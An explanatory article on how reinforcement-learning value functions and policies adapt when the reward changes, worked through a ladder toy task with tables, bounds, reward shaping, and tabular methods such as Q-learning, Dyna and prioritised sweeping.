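# How learned value functions generalise when the reward changes

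## What does a value function store, and in what ways can a reward change?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Sutton and Barto (2015) stress in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that an action may affect not only the immediate reward but also the next situation and all later rewards. Most agents handle these delayed effects by learning a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Learning this estimate takes a lot of experience, and it holds only for the reward the agent was trained on.

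A reward can change while the rest of the environment stays the same. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) give two examples in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*: a firm whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods vary, and an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. What the agent learned under the old reward should still be of some use under the new one, but how much depends on what a value function stores and how the reward changed.

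### States, rewards and values

A state describes the agent's situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history wouldn't improve predictions of what happens next. In each state the agent picks an action. The dynamics, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Together, these form a Markov decision process.

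A policy $\pi$ is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$; $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that has $Q^\pi$ can choose the action with the highest value in its current state, but one that has only $V^\pi$ must also know the immediate rewards and where each action leads.

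Values of neighbouring states constrain one another through the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the optimal policy, the same equation holds with $V^\pi(s')$ replaced by $\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$, the value of the best next action, where the star marks optimal values.

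The equation combines the reward and the dynamics into a single number. With a discount of 0.9, a stored value of 7.29 could stand for a reward of 7.29 now or a reward of 10 three steps later. An agent that keeps only Q therefore cannot look up which of its entries depended on a reward that has since changed. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the reward, so the value function for the sum of two reward functions is the sum of their value functions. This does not hold for the best policy, because a new reward can change which action has the highest value.

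### The ladder task

In a toy problem, an agent stands on a ladder with levels 0 to 5. At each step it can climb one level, for no reward, or stop, which ends the episode. At level 5 it can only stop. Stopping gives a reward of 10 if the level is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

With the threshold at 3, the best plan from level 0 is to climb three times and then cash in, which is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. The table gives the optimal Q-values for three threshold positions, listing the value of climbing before the value of cashing in.

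| Level | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 / 0 | 5.90 / 0 | 8.10 / 0 |
| 1 | 8.10 / 0 | 6.56 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| 2 | 9 / 0 | 7.29 / 0 | 9 / 10 |
| 3 | 9 / 10 | 8.10 / 0 | 9 / 10 |
| 4 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 10 |
| 5 | – / 10 | – / 10 | – / 10 |

If the threshold rises from 3 to 5, the reward function changes in only two places (cashing in at levels 3 and 4), but six of the eleven entries change because four climbing values included the old payout. An agent that keeps its old policy climbs to level 3, cashes in and earns 0, when it could have earned 5.90. If the threshold instead falls to 2, the reward changes in one place and three entries change. The old policy still earns 7.29, while the best policy earns 8.10.

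### How agents store values, and how they correct them

The simplest way to store a value function is in a table with a separate number for every state and action. The table here has eleven numbers. When the agent updates one entry, the others don't change. Tables don't work when states are camera images or board positions, because the agent will almost never see the same state twice.

Function approximation computes values from shared parameters instead. In the linear case, Sutton and Barto write the value as an inner product, $\hat v(s,\mathbf w) = \mathbf w^\top \mathbf x(s)$, where $\mathbf x(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $\mathbf w$ is a list of weights. If the features of a ladder level are the constant 1 and the level itself, two weights cover all six levels. Suppose the agent finds its estimate at level 5 too high by 10 and takes a small gradient step (step size 0.01).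 Its estimate falls by 2.6 at level 5, but also by 1.6 at level 3 and 0.1 at level 0, though it has visited neither. This spillover is useful if the values of the levels really do rise and fall together. A linear function may also be unable to represent the values. With the threshold at 3, the value of cashing in jumps from 0 to 10 between levels 2 and 3, and no straight line in the level does that. A neural network learns its features along with its weights, so it can represent the jump, but it is much harder to predict which other states an update will affect.

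How an agent corrects its values is a separate matter, though discussions often conflate the two. The agent can relearn by acting under the new reward and adjusting its estimates to what it receives. It can replan if it has the new reward function and a model of the dynamics. On the ladder, one sweep of the Bellman equation from level 5 down to level 0 produces the right-hand columns of the table without any new experience. Or it can recombine stored predictions. An agent using successor features stores a forecast of the outcomes its policy will produce separately from the rewards for those outcomes, and multiplies the two again when the rewards change.

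Any of these correction methods can be combined with any store. A table must be relearned from scratch only if it is used without a model, and an agent that combines a neural network with a learned model can replan. When one agent adapts faster than another, the cause may therefore be the store or the correction method, and an experiment that varies both at once cannot separate their effects.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

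Some reward changes alter every stored value without changing any decision. The simplest example is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this never affects which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics. If the ladder's reward is 20 instead of 10, every entry doubles, so the larger entry in each row remains the larger one.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. Every value rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10c$ at a discount of 0.9. In a task that can end early, the constant can change the best policy, because the agent receives it only until the task ends. In the ladder task with threshold 3, adding 2 per step makes cashing in at level 3 worth 12. Climbing on to level 5 first is worth $2 + 1.8 + 0.81 \times 12 = 13.52$, so the agent should go to the top. The switch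 comes at $c = 1.11$. A large enough penalty per step has the opposite effect. With $c = -3$, the old plan from level 0 is worth $-3.03$, while cashing in at once, with no reward except the constant, is worth $-3$, so the best policy is to end the task on the first step.

A less obvious family of reward changes comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, which had gone wrong before. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, quotes a well-known failure from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it earned more reward by circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

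The remedy is to give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, any number the designer likes, and to add to each transition the discounted difference

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Riding away now loses the reward that riding towards had earned. Along any trajectory, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that the return over $T$ steps changes by $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices don't affect the starting state, and in an endless task with bounded potential the other term shrinks to zero. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this guarantees only that no policy can raise its total by looping, and single transitions around a loop may still carry positive bonuses.

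Klassen sets out the proof in terms of Q. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for the best policy, regroup the terms, and the result is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Hence

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^*_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift depends on the state but not the action, so the ranking of actions within a state stays the same. The same identity holds for every policy, good or bad. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that the shift preserves the ordering of all policies from best to worst. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), the soft Q-function, which includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, also shifts by $\Phi(s)$.

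Suppose the potential on the ladder is three times the level. Climbing from levels 0, 1 and 2 then earns bonuses of 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1, and cashing in at level 3 gives $10 - 9 = 1$. The discounted total from level 0 is 7.29, as before. The deduction of 9 is necessary because *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. If a designer adds the climbing bonuses but forgets the deduction, cashing in at level 3 is worth 10 and climbing on to the top is worth 11.25. Adding a constant reward $c$ causes trouble for the same reason. It is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a flat potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$, which is harmless until the episode ends in a state where the potential should be zero.

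Klassen points out that in the extreme case where $\Phi$ equals the old optimal value function, the new optimal value of every state is 0. All the agent's old state values may then be wrong while its policy is still optimal.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists another safe change, which is to redistribute a reward over the possible next states while keeping its average for each action. This alters no values. Apart from this, Ng, Harada and Russell prove that potential differences and positive rescaling are the only transition-based changes that are safe without further assumptions about the problem. Other changes can still be safe in a particular problem. For example, with the threshold at 3, cutting the payout at levels 4 and 5 from 10 to 5 leaves the best action the same at every level. This cut is not a potential difference, because at level 4 it lowers the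 value of cashing in by 5 but the value of climbing by only 4.5. It is safe only because of the problem's dynamics. If climbing from level 4 returned the agent to level 3, the same cut would make climbing (worth 9) better than cashing in (worth 5).

A safe change can still disrupt an agent that keeps learning. Suppose the ladder's payout halves everywhere, and a tabular agent cashes in at level 3 and receives 5. It lowers that entry towards 5, but the neighbouring entry, the value of climbing, is still 9. For several episodes the agent will climb past the best place to stop, until the remaining entries have come down too. If it had frozen its table, it would have kept stopping at the best level. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner receiving potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial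 Q-values include the potential. A fully trained agent that starts receiving shaping rewards therefore learns like an unshaped agent with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values in every state $s$. If it knows $\Phi$, it can repair the table with one subtraction per entry.

### Changes that can move the best policy

The remaining kinds of change are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A change at one place alters the reward for a single state and action, and its effect depends on its size and position. For example, if the threshold is 3 and only the payout at level 5 rises, the best policy stays the same until that payout exceeds 11.11. Between 11.11 and 12.35, the best action changes at level 4, which an agent starting from level 0 never reaches under the best policy. Above 12.35, the best action also changes at level 3, and the agent should go to the top.

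Moving a goal takes the reward away from one place and puts it in another. Suppose the ladder gave a reward only at exactly level 3, and then only at exactly level 4. The old policy would earn 0 after the change, and the best policy would earn 6.56. The old policy's first three climbs would still be right, but it would stop one step too soon.

When a payout threshold moves, every outcome between the old and new thresholds gains or loses its reward. The direction of the move matters more than the number of outcomes affected. If the threshold rises from 3 to 5, the agent's first attempt fails, which is immediate evidence of the change, but if it falls from 3 to 2, the agent keeps receiving the reward of 10 it expects and has no evidence that anything changed.

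### Measuring adaptation

Performance immediately after the change is the value, under the new reward, of the policy the agent follows before it learns anything about the new task. Barreto and colleagues judge transfer this way, letting the agent know the new reward but not yet improve its policy on it. For the old ladder policy, this value is 0 when the threshold rises to 5 and 7.29 when it falls to 2.

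Time to recover is the number of environment steps or episodes until performance comes within some margin of the new best and stays there. It excludes computation, so an agent that replans can recover in zero steps after a long calculation. The margin needs to be stated because it can change the result. The old policy's 7.29 is exactly 90 per cent of the new best of 8.10, so with a 10 per cent margin the agent counts as recovered from the lower threshold before it detects any change, while with a 5 per cent margin it may never recover.

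Total regret adds up the shortfall over all episodes after the change:

$$\sum_{k} \left( V^*_{\text{new}}(s_0) - V^{\pi_k}_{\text{new}}(s_0) \right),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$. An agent that earns nothing for 100 episodes after the threshold rises to 5, and then finds the best policy, has a regret of about 590. One that never discovers the lower threshold of 2 loses only 0.81 an episode, but it reaches the same total after 729 episodes and goes on losing.

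The final level is the performance an agent reaches once further learning no longer changes it. It can stay below the best possible performance indefinitely, for example if the agent never again tries cashing in at level 2.

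## How far can a change of reward move the values and the best policy?

If no entry of the reward function changes by more than some number $e$, that alone limits how far the optimal values can move and how much an agent can lose by keeping its old policy. Barreto and colleagues prove both limits in a few lines, as steps towards their transfer guarantee for successor features.

### The two bounds

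Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between an old optimal Q-value and the new one for the same state and action. To limit it, subtract the old Bellman equation from the new one. The immediate rewards differ by at most $e$. The dynamics are the same in both equations, so the agent reaches the same next states with the same probabilities. The best values there differ by at most $\Delta$, which the discount reduces to $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore

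$$\Delta \le e + \gamma\Delta, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is what an agent would gain or lose if its reward were off by $e$ at every step forever, since $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots$ adds up to $e/(1-\gamma)$. The value of any fixed policy also moves by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, by the same argument with the policy's next action in place of the best one.

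Now let $\pi$ be the old optimal policy. Its value under the old reward was the old optimal value, so its loss under the new reward splits into two parts:

$$V^*_{\text{new}}(s) - V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}(s) = \big[V^*_{\text{new}}(s) - V^*_{\text{old}}(s)\big] + \big[V^{\pi}_{\text{old}}(s) - V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}(s)\big] \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first bracket compares two optimal values and the second compares one fixed policy with itself. Each is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.

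No smaller constant would hold for every problem. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers forever, both give a reward of 5, and it always pulls the left one. If the left lever's reward drops to 4 and the right one's rises to 6, then $e = 1$, and an agent that keeps pulling left gets 2 less per step than it could. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted loss is 20, which equals the bound.

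The loss bound holds without any experience of the new task. It also applies to an agent that replans using an imperfect estimate of the new reward. If the estimate is within $e$ of the true reward everywhere, the resulting policy's value is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the best policy. The factor multiplying $e$ is 20 at a discount of 0.9 and 200 at 0.99, so the bound is only informative for small changes or short horizons.

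### When the best policy cannot change

The action gap of a state is the difference between the Q-values of its best and second-best actions. A reward change of at most $e$ per step can lower the best action's Q-value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ and raise the second-best action's by at most the same amount. If the gap is larger than $2e/(1-\gamma)$, the best action therefore stays the best. If this holds in every state, the old policy is still optimal under the new reward.

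On the ladder with the threshold at 3, the gaps at levels 0, 1 and 2 are 7.29, 8.10 and 9. At levels 3 and 4 the gap is only 1, because cashing in is worth 10 and climbing is worth 9. The condition becomes $20e < 1$, so the policy is guaranteed to stay the best only if reward changes are below 0.05, or half a per cent of the payout.

That is stricter than this problem requires. The most harmful change of size $e$ would cut the payout at level 4 to $10 - e$, add a reward of $e$ for climbing and raise the payout at level 5 to $10 + e$. Climbing is then worth $e + 0.9(10 + e)$, which overtakes cashing in only when $e$ reaches about 0.34. The general condition is too strict by a factor of seven because it allows for a change at every step of an endless task. Failing the gap test also doesn't imply a large loss, because the old policy loses very little when a change is only just big enough to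 reverse the order of two actions.

### The bounds on the ladder

When the threshold rises from 3 to 5, cashing in at levels 3 and 4 gives a reward of 0 instead of 10, so $e = 10$. The upper bounds are then 100 for the change in the optimal values and 200 for the old policy's loss, although no value on the ladder exceeds 10.

| Level | Best value, threshold 3 | Best value, threshold 5 | Old policy, threshold 5 | Loss from keeping it |
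|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.10 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The optimal state values move by at most 1.9, at level 3, but the old policy loses up to 9. A reader who compares only the second and third columns would miss this loss and might conclude that the two tasks are nearly the same.

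At level 4, the old optimal value comes from cashing in, and the new one comes from climbing one more level first. The two values are close, so a good plan still exists at level 4, but the old agent doesn't follow it. In the formula for the loss, the first bracket is $9 - 10 = -1$ and the second is $10 - 0 = 10$, so all of the harm comes from the second, and the first slightly reduces it. A practitioner should therefore check how the new reward affects the old policy's path. For a fixed policy, the change in value is exactly the expected discounted sum of the reward changes along its path. Anyone who has recordings of the old policy and knows the new reward can estimate that sum by re-scoring the recordings.

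Knowing the direction of the change also tightens the bound. Raising the threshold never increases any reward, so the optimal values cannot rise and the first bracket is zero or negative. The loss is then at most the fall in the old policy's own value, which is 10 at levels 3 and 4. This is much closer to the true losses of 8.10 and 9 than the general bound of 200.

Raising the payout from 10 to 20 with the threshold fixed at 3 also gives $e = 10$, and the general bound again allows a loss of 200. The optimal values move by up to 10, over five times as far as when the threshold rose, but the loss is zero.

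Rescaling the old reward before measuring $e$ removes this false alarm. The old policy is also optimal for the old reward multiplied by any positive constant, so we can choose the constant that brings the old reward closest to the new one. For the doubled payout, a constant of 2 gives $e = 0$ and a loss bound of zero. For the raised threshold, the best constant is one half, which leaves a difference of 5 at levels 3, 4 and 5 and lowers the loss bound from 200 to 100. The rest of the gap between the bound and the true loss arises because the bound ignores where the reward changes.

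### Bounds that follow the dynamics

Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for each state and action separately. (A function is Lipschitz if its output moves by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. Here the input is the task and the output is its optimal value.) Their result also covers changes in the dynamics. When the dynamics are fixed, the distance between two tasks reduces to

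$$d(s,a) = |r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)| + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} d(s',a'),$$

and no optimal Q-value moves by more than $d(s,a)$. This is the Bellman equation with the size of the reward change in place of the reward, so $d$ measures how much change an agent could run into if it went looking for it.

When the ladder's threshold rises from 3 to 5, $d$ is 10 for cashing in at levels 3 and 4 and 0 at level 5. For climbing from levels 0 to 4, $d$ is 7.29, 8.10, 9, 9 and 0 respectively. The values can therefore move by at most 10, instead of 100, and those for cashing in at levels 3 and 4, where the payout disappeared, move by exactly 10. Combined with the matching bound for a fixed policy, which Lecarpentier and colleagues also prove, this limits the loss to 20.

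The action-gap test improves even more. An old best action is still at least as good as a rival if its lead is at least the sum of the two actions' distances. At levels 0, 1 and 2, the lead equals the sum (7.29, 8.10 and 9), so climbing is still a best action. At levels 3 and 4, the lead is 1 but the sums are 19 and 10, so the test cannot guarantee that cashing in is still a best action. These are the only levels where the best action changes. In general, a failed test does not prove that the best action has changed, but it shows where to check first.

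The formula also implies that effects fade with distance. If the reward changes at only one state, $h$ steps away, the value can move by at most $\gamma^h e/(1-\gamma)$. A planner with little computing time may not propagate even this change back to distant states. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Pham and Dam, 2026) studies a planner that first updates the states whose stored values disagree most with the Bellman equation. It proves that, with an exact model and a table of values, the standard version of this planner has not queued any state more than $K$ steps from the changed one after $K$ updates. The error left in those states is limited because the effect of the change fades with distance.

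Computing $d$ exactly requires the dynamics and both reward functions, and an agent that has all three can simply replan. Lecarpentier and colleagues therefore aim the method at agents that know each task only in part. Their algorithm, LRMax, builds on RMax, an older tabular method that treats every unfamiliar action as if it earned the maximum reward forever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, that optimistic starting value is 10. If the old task's value plus an upper estimate of the distance is smaller, LRMax starts from that sum instead. With high probability the sum is never below the true optimal value, so the old task doesn't lead the agent to reject a good action. In the worst case, LRMax needs as much experience as RMax starting from nothing.

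Lecarpentier and colleagues use a T-shaped maze to show what can go wrong without such a guarantee. The reward moves from the end of one arm to the end of the other. A 2016 method by Song and colleagues matches states with similar immediate rewards and transitions, so it copies the old values along the whole corridor and sends the agent into the wrong arm. The longer the corridor, the longer the agent takes to unlearn these values. Lecarpentier's distance avoids the mistake because it carries the difference in the arms' rewards back along the corridor.

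In the main experiment on LRMax, the agent faced 15 tasks drawn from a set of five on an 11-by-11 grid. Three goal cells in one corner gave rewards between 0.8 and 1, and the chance of slipping into a wrong move varied from 0 to 0.1. LRMax benefited from its second task onwards, while an earlier method, MaxQInit, did not benefit until the twelfth. The test favours transfer because the goals were always in the same corner, so an old route was always fairly good. The dynamics varied along with the reward, so the test doesn't show how much LRMax gains when only the reward changes.

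How much LRMax helps depends on knowing in advance how far tasks can differ. If no reward changes by more than 0.1 and the dynamics are fixed, the distance adds up to at most 1 at a discount of 0.9, well below the starting value of 10. But moving a threshold changes some rewards by the full payout. If the agent doesn't know which ones, it must allow for a change of 1 everywhere, which brings the distance to 10. The old values then can't lower any starting values until the agent has explored.

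### Rewards that keep drifting

All these bounds compare one old reward with one new one. If rewards change continually, an agent that updates its values from experience is always somewhat behind. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, an October 2026 preprint without experiments, bounds how far behind. The agent estimates the value of a fixed policy by temporal-difference learning: in each round it moves its estimate for every state a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the sampled reward plus the discounted estimate for the sampled next state. If $v_t$ is the estimate in round $t$ and $v^*_t$ the true value function, the total expected squared error over $T$ rounds is at most

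$$\frac{\|v_1 - v_1^*\|^2}{\eta(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2\, T}{(1-\gamma)\,(2-\eta(1-\gamma))} + \frac{W}{\eta^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The three terms come from the initial error, the sampling noise (whose size is at most $\sigma^2$) and the movement of the true values. $W$ adds up the squared distances the true values move between rounds, so a sudden change adds more than a gradual one of the same total size. A value that jumps by 10 adds 100 to $W$, while one that moves by 10 in 100 equal steps adds only 1. With fixed dynamics, $W$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the corresponding sum for the rewards.

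A larger step size $\eta$ reduces the first and last terms and increases the noise. If the initial estimate is exact, the best compromise is

$$\eta = \left(\frac{2W}{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma^2\, T}\right)^{1/3},$$

provided this is no more than 1. Eight times as much movement therefore calls for a step size only twice as large. In a one-state model with Gaussian noise, and for a certain range of $W$, Khodadadian proves that no estimator can improve on the resulting error by more than a constant factor, even with access to future observations. The constants are far apart, however: 2 in the upper bound and 1/4096 in the lower one.

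The formula is more useful for choosing a step size than for predicting an error. In the temporal-difference version, the noise cap includes $2\gamma^2$ times the square of the largest possible value. With rewards up to 10 and a discount of 0.9, the largest possible value is 100 and the cap is at least 16,200, even if nothing in the environment is random. At a step size of 0.1, the noise term alone allows a typical error of about 90.

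The proof also assumes a simulator that can sample from every state in every round, and a long-run distribution of states that is the same in all rounds and gives every state positive weight. With a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, the second assumption means the policy must keep returning to every state. The old ladder policy fails to do this even if each episode leads back to level 0, because it never visits levels 4 and 5. Since the policy is fixed, the bound applies only to policy evaluation. After the threshold rises to 5, an agent could perfectly track the fall in its old policy's value to 0 and still cash in at level 3.

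## How does an agent with a table adapt?

When the reward changes, an agent that stores only a table of Q-values must relearn by acting, because it has no model of the dynamics to plan with. An agent that also stores the dynamics can replan exactly, but it needs much more memory. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a Q-table has 4,000 entries, while a full list of transition probabilities has 4 million.

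### Value iteration

The standard way to replan is value iteration, which uses the Bellman equation for the best policy as an update rule:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big].$$

One sweep applies this rule once to every state. For each pair of state and action, the planner sums over up to $S$ possible next states, so a sweep over $S$ states and $A$ actions takes up to $S^2A$ multiplications, or $SA$ if every action has a single possible outcome. The planner repeats the sweep until the values stop changing or change by less than a small tolerance.

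Suppose the ladder's threshold rises from 3 to 5 and the planner knows it. If each sweep uses only the values from the sweep before, a planner starting from zero needs six sweeps, because the payout at level 5 travels down one level per sweep. Starting from the old values takes five, since level 5 is already correct:

| Level | Old value | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 | Sweep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
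| 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Starting from the old values saves only one sweep here, and it rarely saves many. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at a discount of 0.9, cutting the starting error to a fifth saves about 15 sweeps, whatever accuracy is required.

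The agent can act well long before its values settle. In the first sweep, the planner compares cashing in under the new reward with climbing under the old values. At levels 3 and 4, cashing in is worth 0 and climbing is worth 9, and climbing is also worth more at the lower levels. The agent therefore has the right action at every level after one lookahead, although four of its six values are still wrong.

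This doesn't work for every change. Halving the payout with the threshold at 3 doesn't change the best policy, but it can mislead a planner just as it misleads a learning agent. If the agent looks ahead once, it compares 5 for cashing in at level 3 with 9 for climbing, so it would climb to the top and earn 2.95 instead of 3.65. The planner needs three sweeps to correct this. The number of sweeps it needs before it can act well therefore depends on whether the outdated values favour the wrong action, and a change that keeps the best policy the same can take more sweeps than one that alters it.

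### Q-learning

Without a model, the usual tabular method is Q-learning. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. When an action ends the episode, there is no next state and the estimate is just the reward. An update takes almost no computation, but the agent must take a real action for each one.

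An agent has a fully converged table for threshold 3 and a step size of 0.1. It always chooses the action with the higher entry, and it cashes in when the two entries are equal. Nobody tells it that the threshold is now 5. The table shows the agent's entries at levels 3 and 4 after each episode, with the entry for climbing listed before the entry for cashing in.

| Episode | Cashes in at | Payout | Level 3 | Level 4 |
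|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 / 8.10 | 9 / 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 / 8.10 | 9 / 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8.91 / 8.10 | 9 / 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 8.83 / 8.10 | 9 / 8.10 |

The agent fails four times before its first payout, for a total regret of 23.6. It fails twice at each level because the first failure only lowers the value of cashing in to equal that of climbing. With any step size above 0.1, one failure per level is enough to make the agent climb.

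The details of the rule affect how quickly the agent adapts. If the agent breaks ties by climbing, it gets its first payout in episode 3 but fails again in episode 4. If it averages all the rewards it has received, it adapts much more slowly. After 1,000 successful payouts at level 3, it needs 112 failures before the average for cashing in there drops below 9. With a constant step size, the agent forgets old rewards faster, but its estimates have the extra noise in Khodadadian's bound.

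The table is still wrong after the agent has recovered. Cashing in at level 3 is worth nothing, but its entry stays at 8.10 because the agent no longer tries it. Sutton and Barto note that Q-learning converges to the optimal values only if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes meet a certain condition. A greedy agent doesn't keep updating every pair, and it recovers on the ladder because its old entries for climbing happened to be high enough to make it climb.

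### Dyna and prioritised sweeping

An agent can also learn a model while it acts and use the model to learn more from each real step. Dyna-Q, described by Sutton and Barto, makes the ordinary Q-learning update after each action and records the reward and next state in its model. It then picks $n$ state-action pairs it has tried before, looks up the model's prediction for each, and applies the same Q-learning rule to these imagined steps.

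In a maze with 47 open squares and a reward only at the goal, an agent without planning took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, even though its step size and exploration rate had been tuned for this case. An agent that made 5 imagined updates per real step took about five episodes, and one that made 50 took three. This experiment measures learning from scratch, where an agent without planning extends its route by about one square per episode. It doesn't directly measure adaptation to a changed reward.

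On the ladder, a Dyna agent with time to plan fully between episodes fails twice after the threshold rises. The first failure corrects the model's reward at level 3, but the model still has a payout of 10 at level 4, so the agent next plans to cash in there. The second failure corrects that entry too. An agent told about the new threshold would not fail at all. A learned model can therefore be correct about the dynamics while its rewards are out of date, and planning only spreads the outdated rewards further.

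The problem is worse when the change is an improvement. Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut in another maze after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact. Two of their three Dyna agents never used it, because their models contained no shortcut, and more planning made them less likely to look for one. This experiment changed a wall rather than a reward, but lowering a payout threshold also leaves the old plan working. The third agent, Dyna-Q+, found the shortcut. When it plans, it adds a bonus of $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ to the reward of any action it hasn't tried for $\tau$ steps, where $\kappa$ is a small constant.

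The bonus can take a long time to work. If the ladder's threshold falls from 3 to 2, the bonus for cashing in at level 2 has to make up for a lead of at least 9. With $\kappa = 0.1$, this takes at least 8,100 steps, or around 2,000 episodes. A larger $\kappa$ shortens the wait but makes the agent waste more steps retrying actions that haven't changed. Machado writes in the lecture slides *CMPUT 655 Introduction to RL* that Dyna-Q+ "sometimes works".

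Dyna-Q chooses its imagined updates at random, and most of them change nothing. Prioritised sweeping works backwards from whatever has changed:

1. Compute how much each affected entry would move if the planner updated it now, and put it in a queue if the movement exceeds a small threshold.
2. Take the entry with the largest movement from the queue and update it.
3. Find all state-action pairs that lead into that state, compute how much they would now move, and queue those that exceed the threshold.
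4. Repeat until the queue is empty or the time runs out.

When the ladder's threshold rises to 5 and the planner's model includes the change, the queue starts with the entries for cashing in at levels 3 and 4. The changes then spread to the entries for climbing at levels 3, 2, 1 and 0. If ties go to the higher level, this takes six updates, one for each entry that has to change. Five full sweeps of the eleven entries would take 55 updates. Sutton and Barto report that in mazes, prioritised sweeping often finds the best route 5 to 10 times faster than unprioritised planning.

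No method can always be this quick. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, consider a planner that must keep the value of the starting state roughly up to date while one state-action pair changes at a time. They prove that in the worst case the average computing time per change is nearly proportional to $SAH$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. This is almost as much work as looking at every entry, and they suggest that restarting may be better than updating. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. The proof changes transitions rather than rewards, but the changes redirect states to an ending with a reward or one without, so the planner faces much the same difficulty as when rewards appear and disappear. If the only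 change is a new action, the computing time depends on $H$ and the required accuracy but not on the number of states.

### When part of the table is empty

All the recoveries so far relied on the agent having been to the top of the ladder. Suppose instead that it found the payout at level 3 early on and never climbed higher. Its entries for levels 4 and 5 are still zero, and so is its entry for climbing from level 3. This did no harm under the old reward, because the best policy never climbed past level 3.

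When the threshold rises to 5, cashing in at level 3 fails, and its entry falls from 10 to 9, 8.10, 7.29 and so on. The entry never drops below zero, so climbing never looks better, and the agent cashes in at level 3 forever, losing 5.90 per episode. A model built from the same experience doesn't help. Even given the new reward function, the agent can't plan a route to level 5, because the model has no record of where climbing from level 3 leads.

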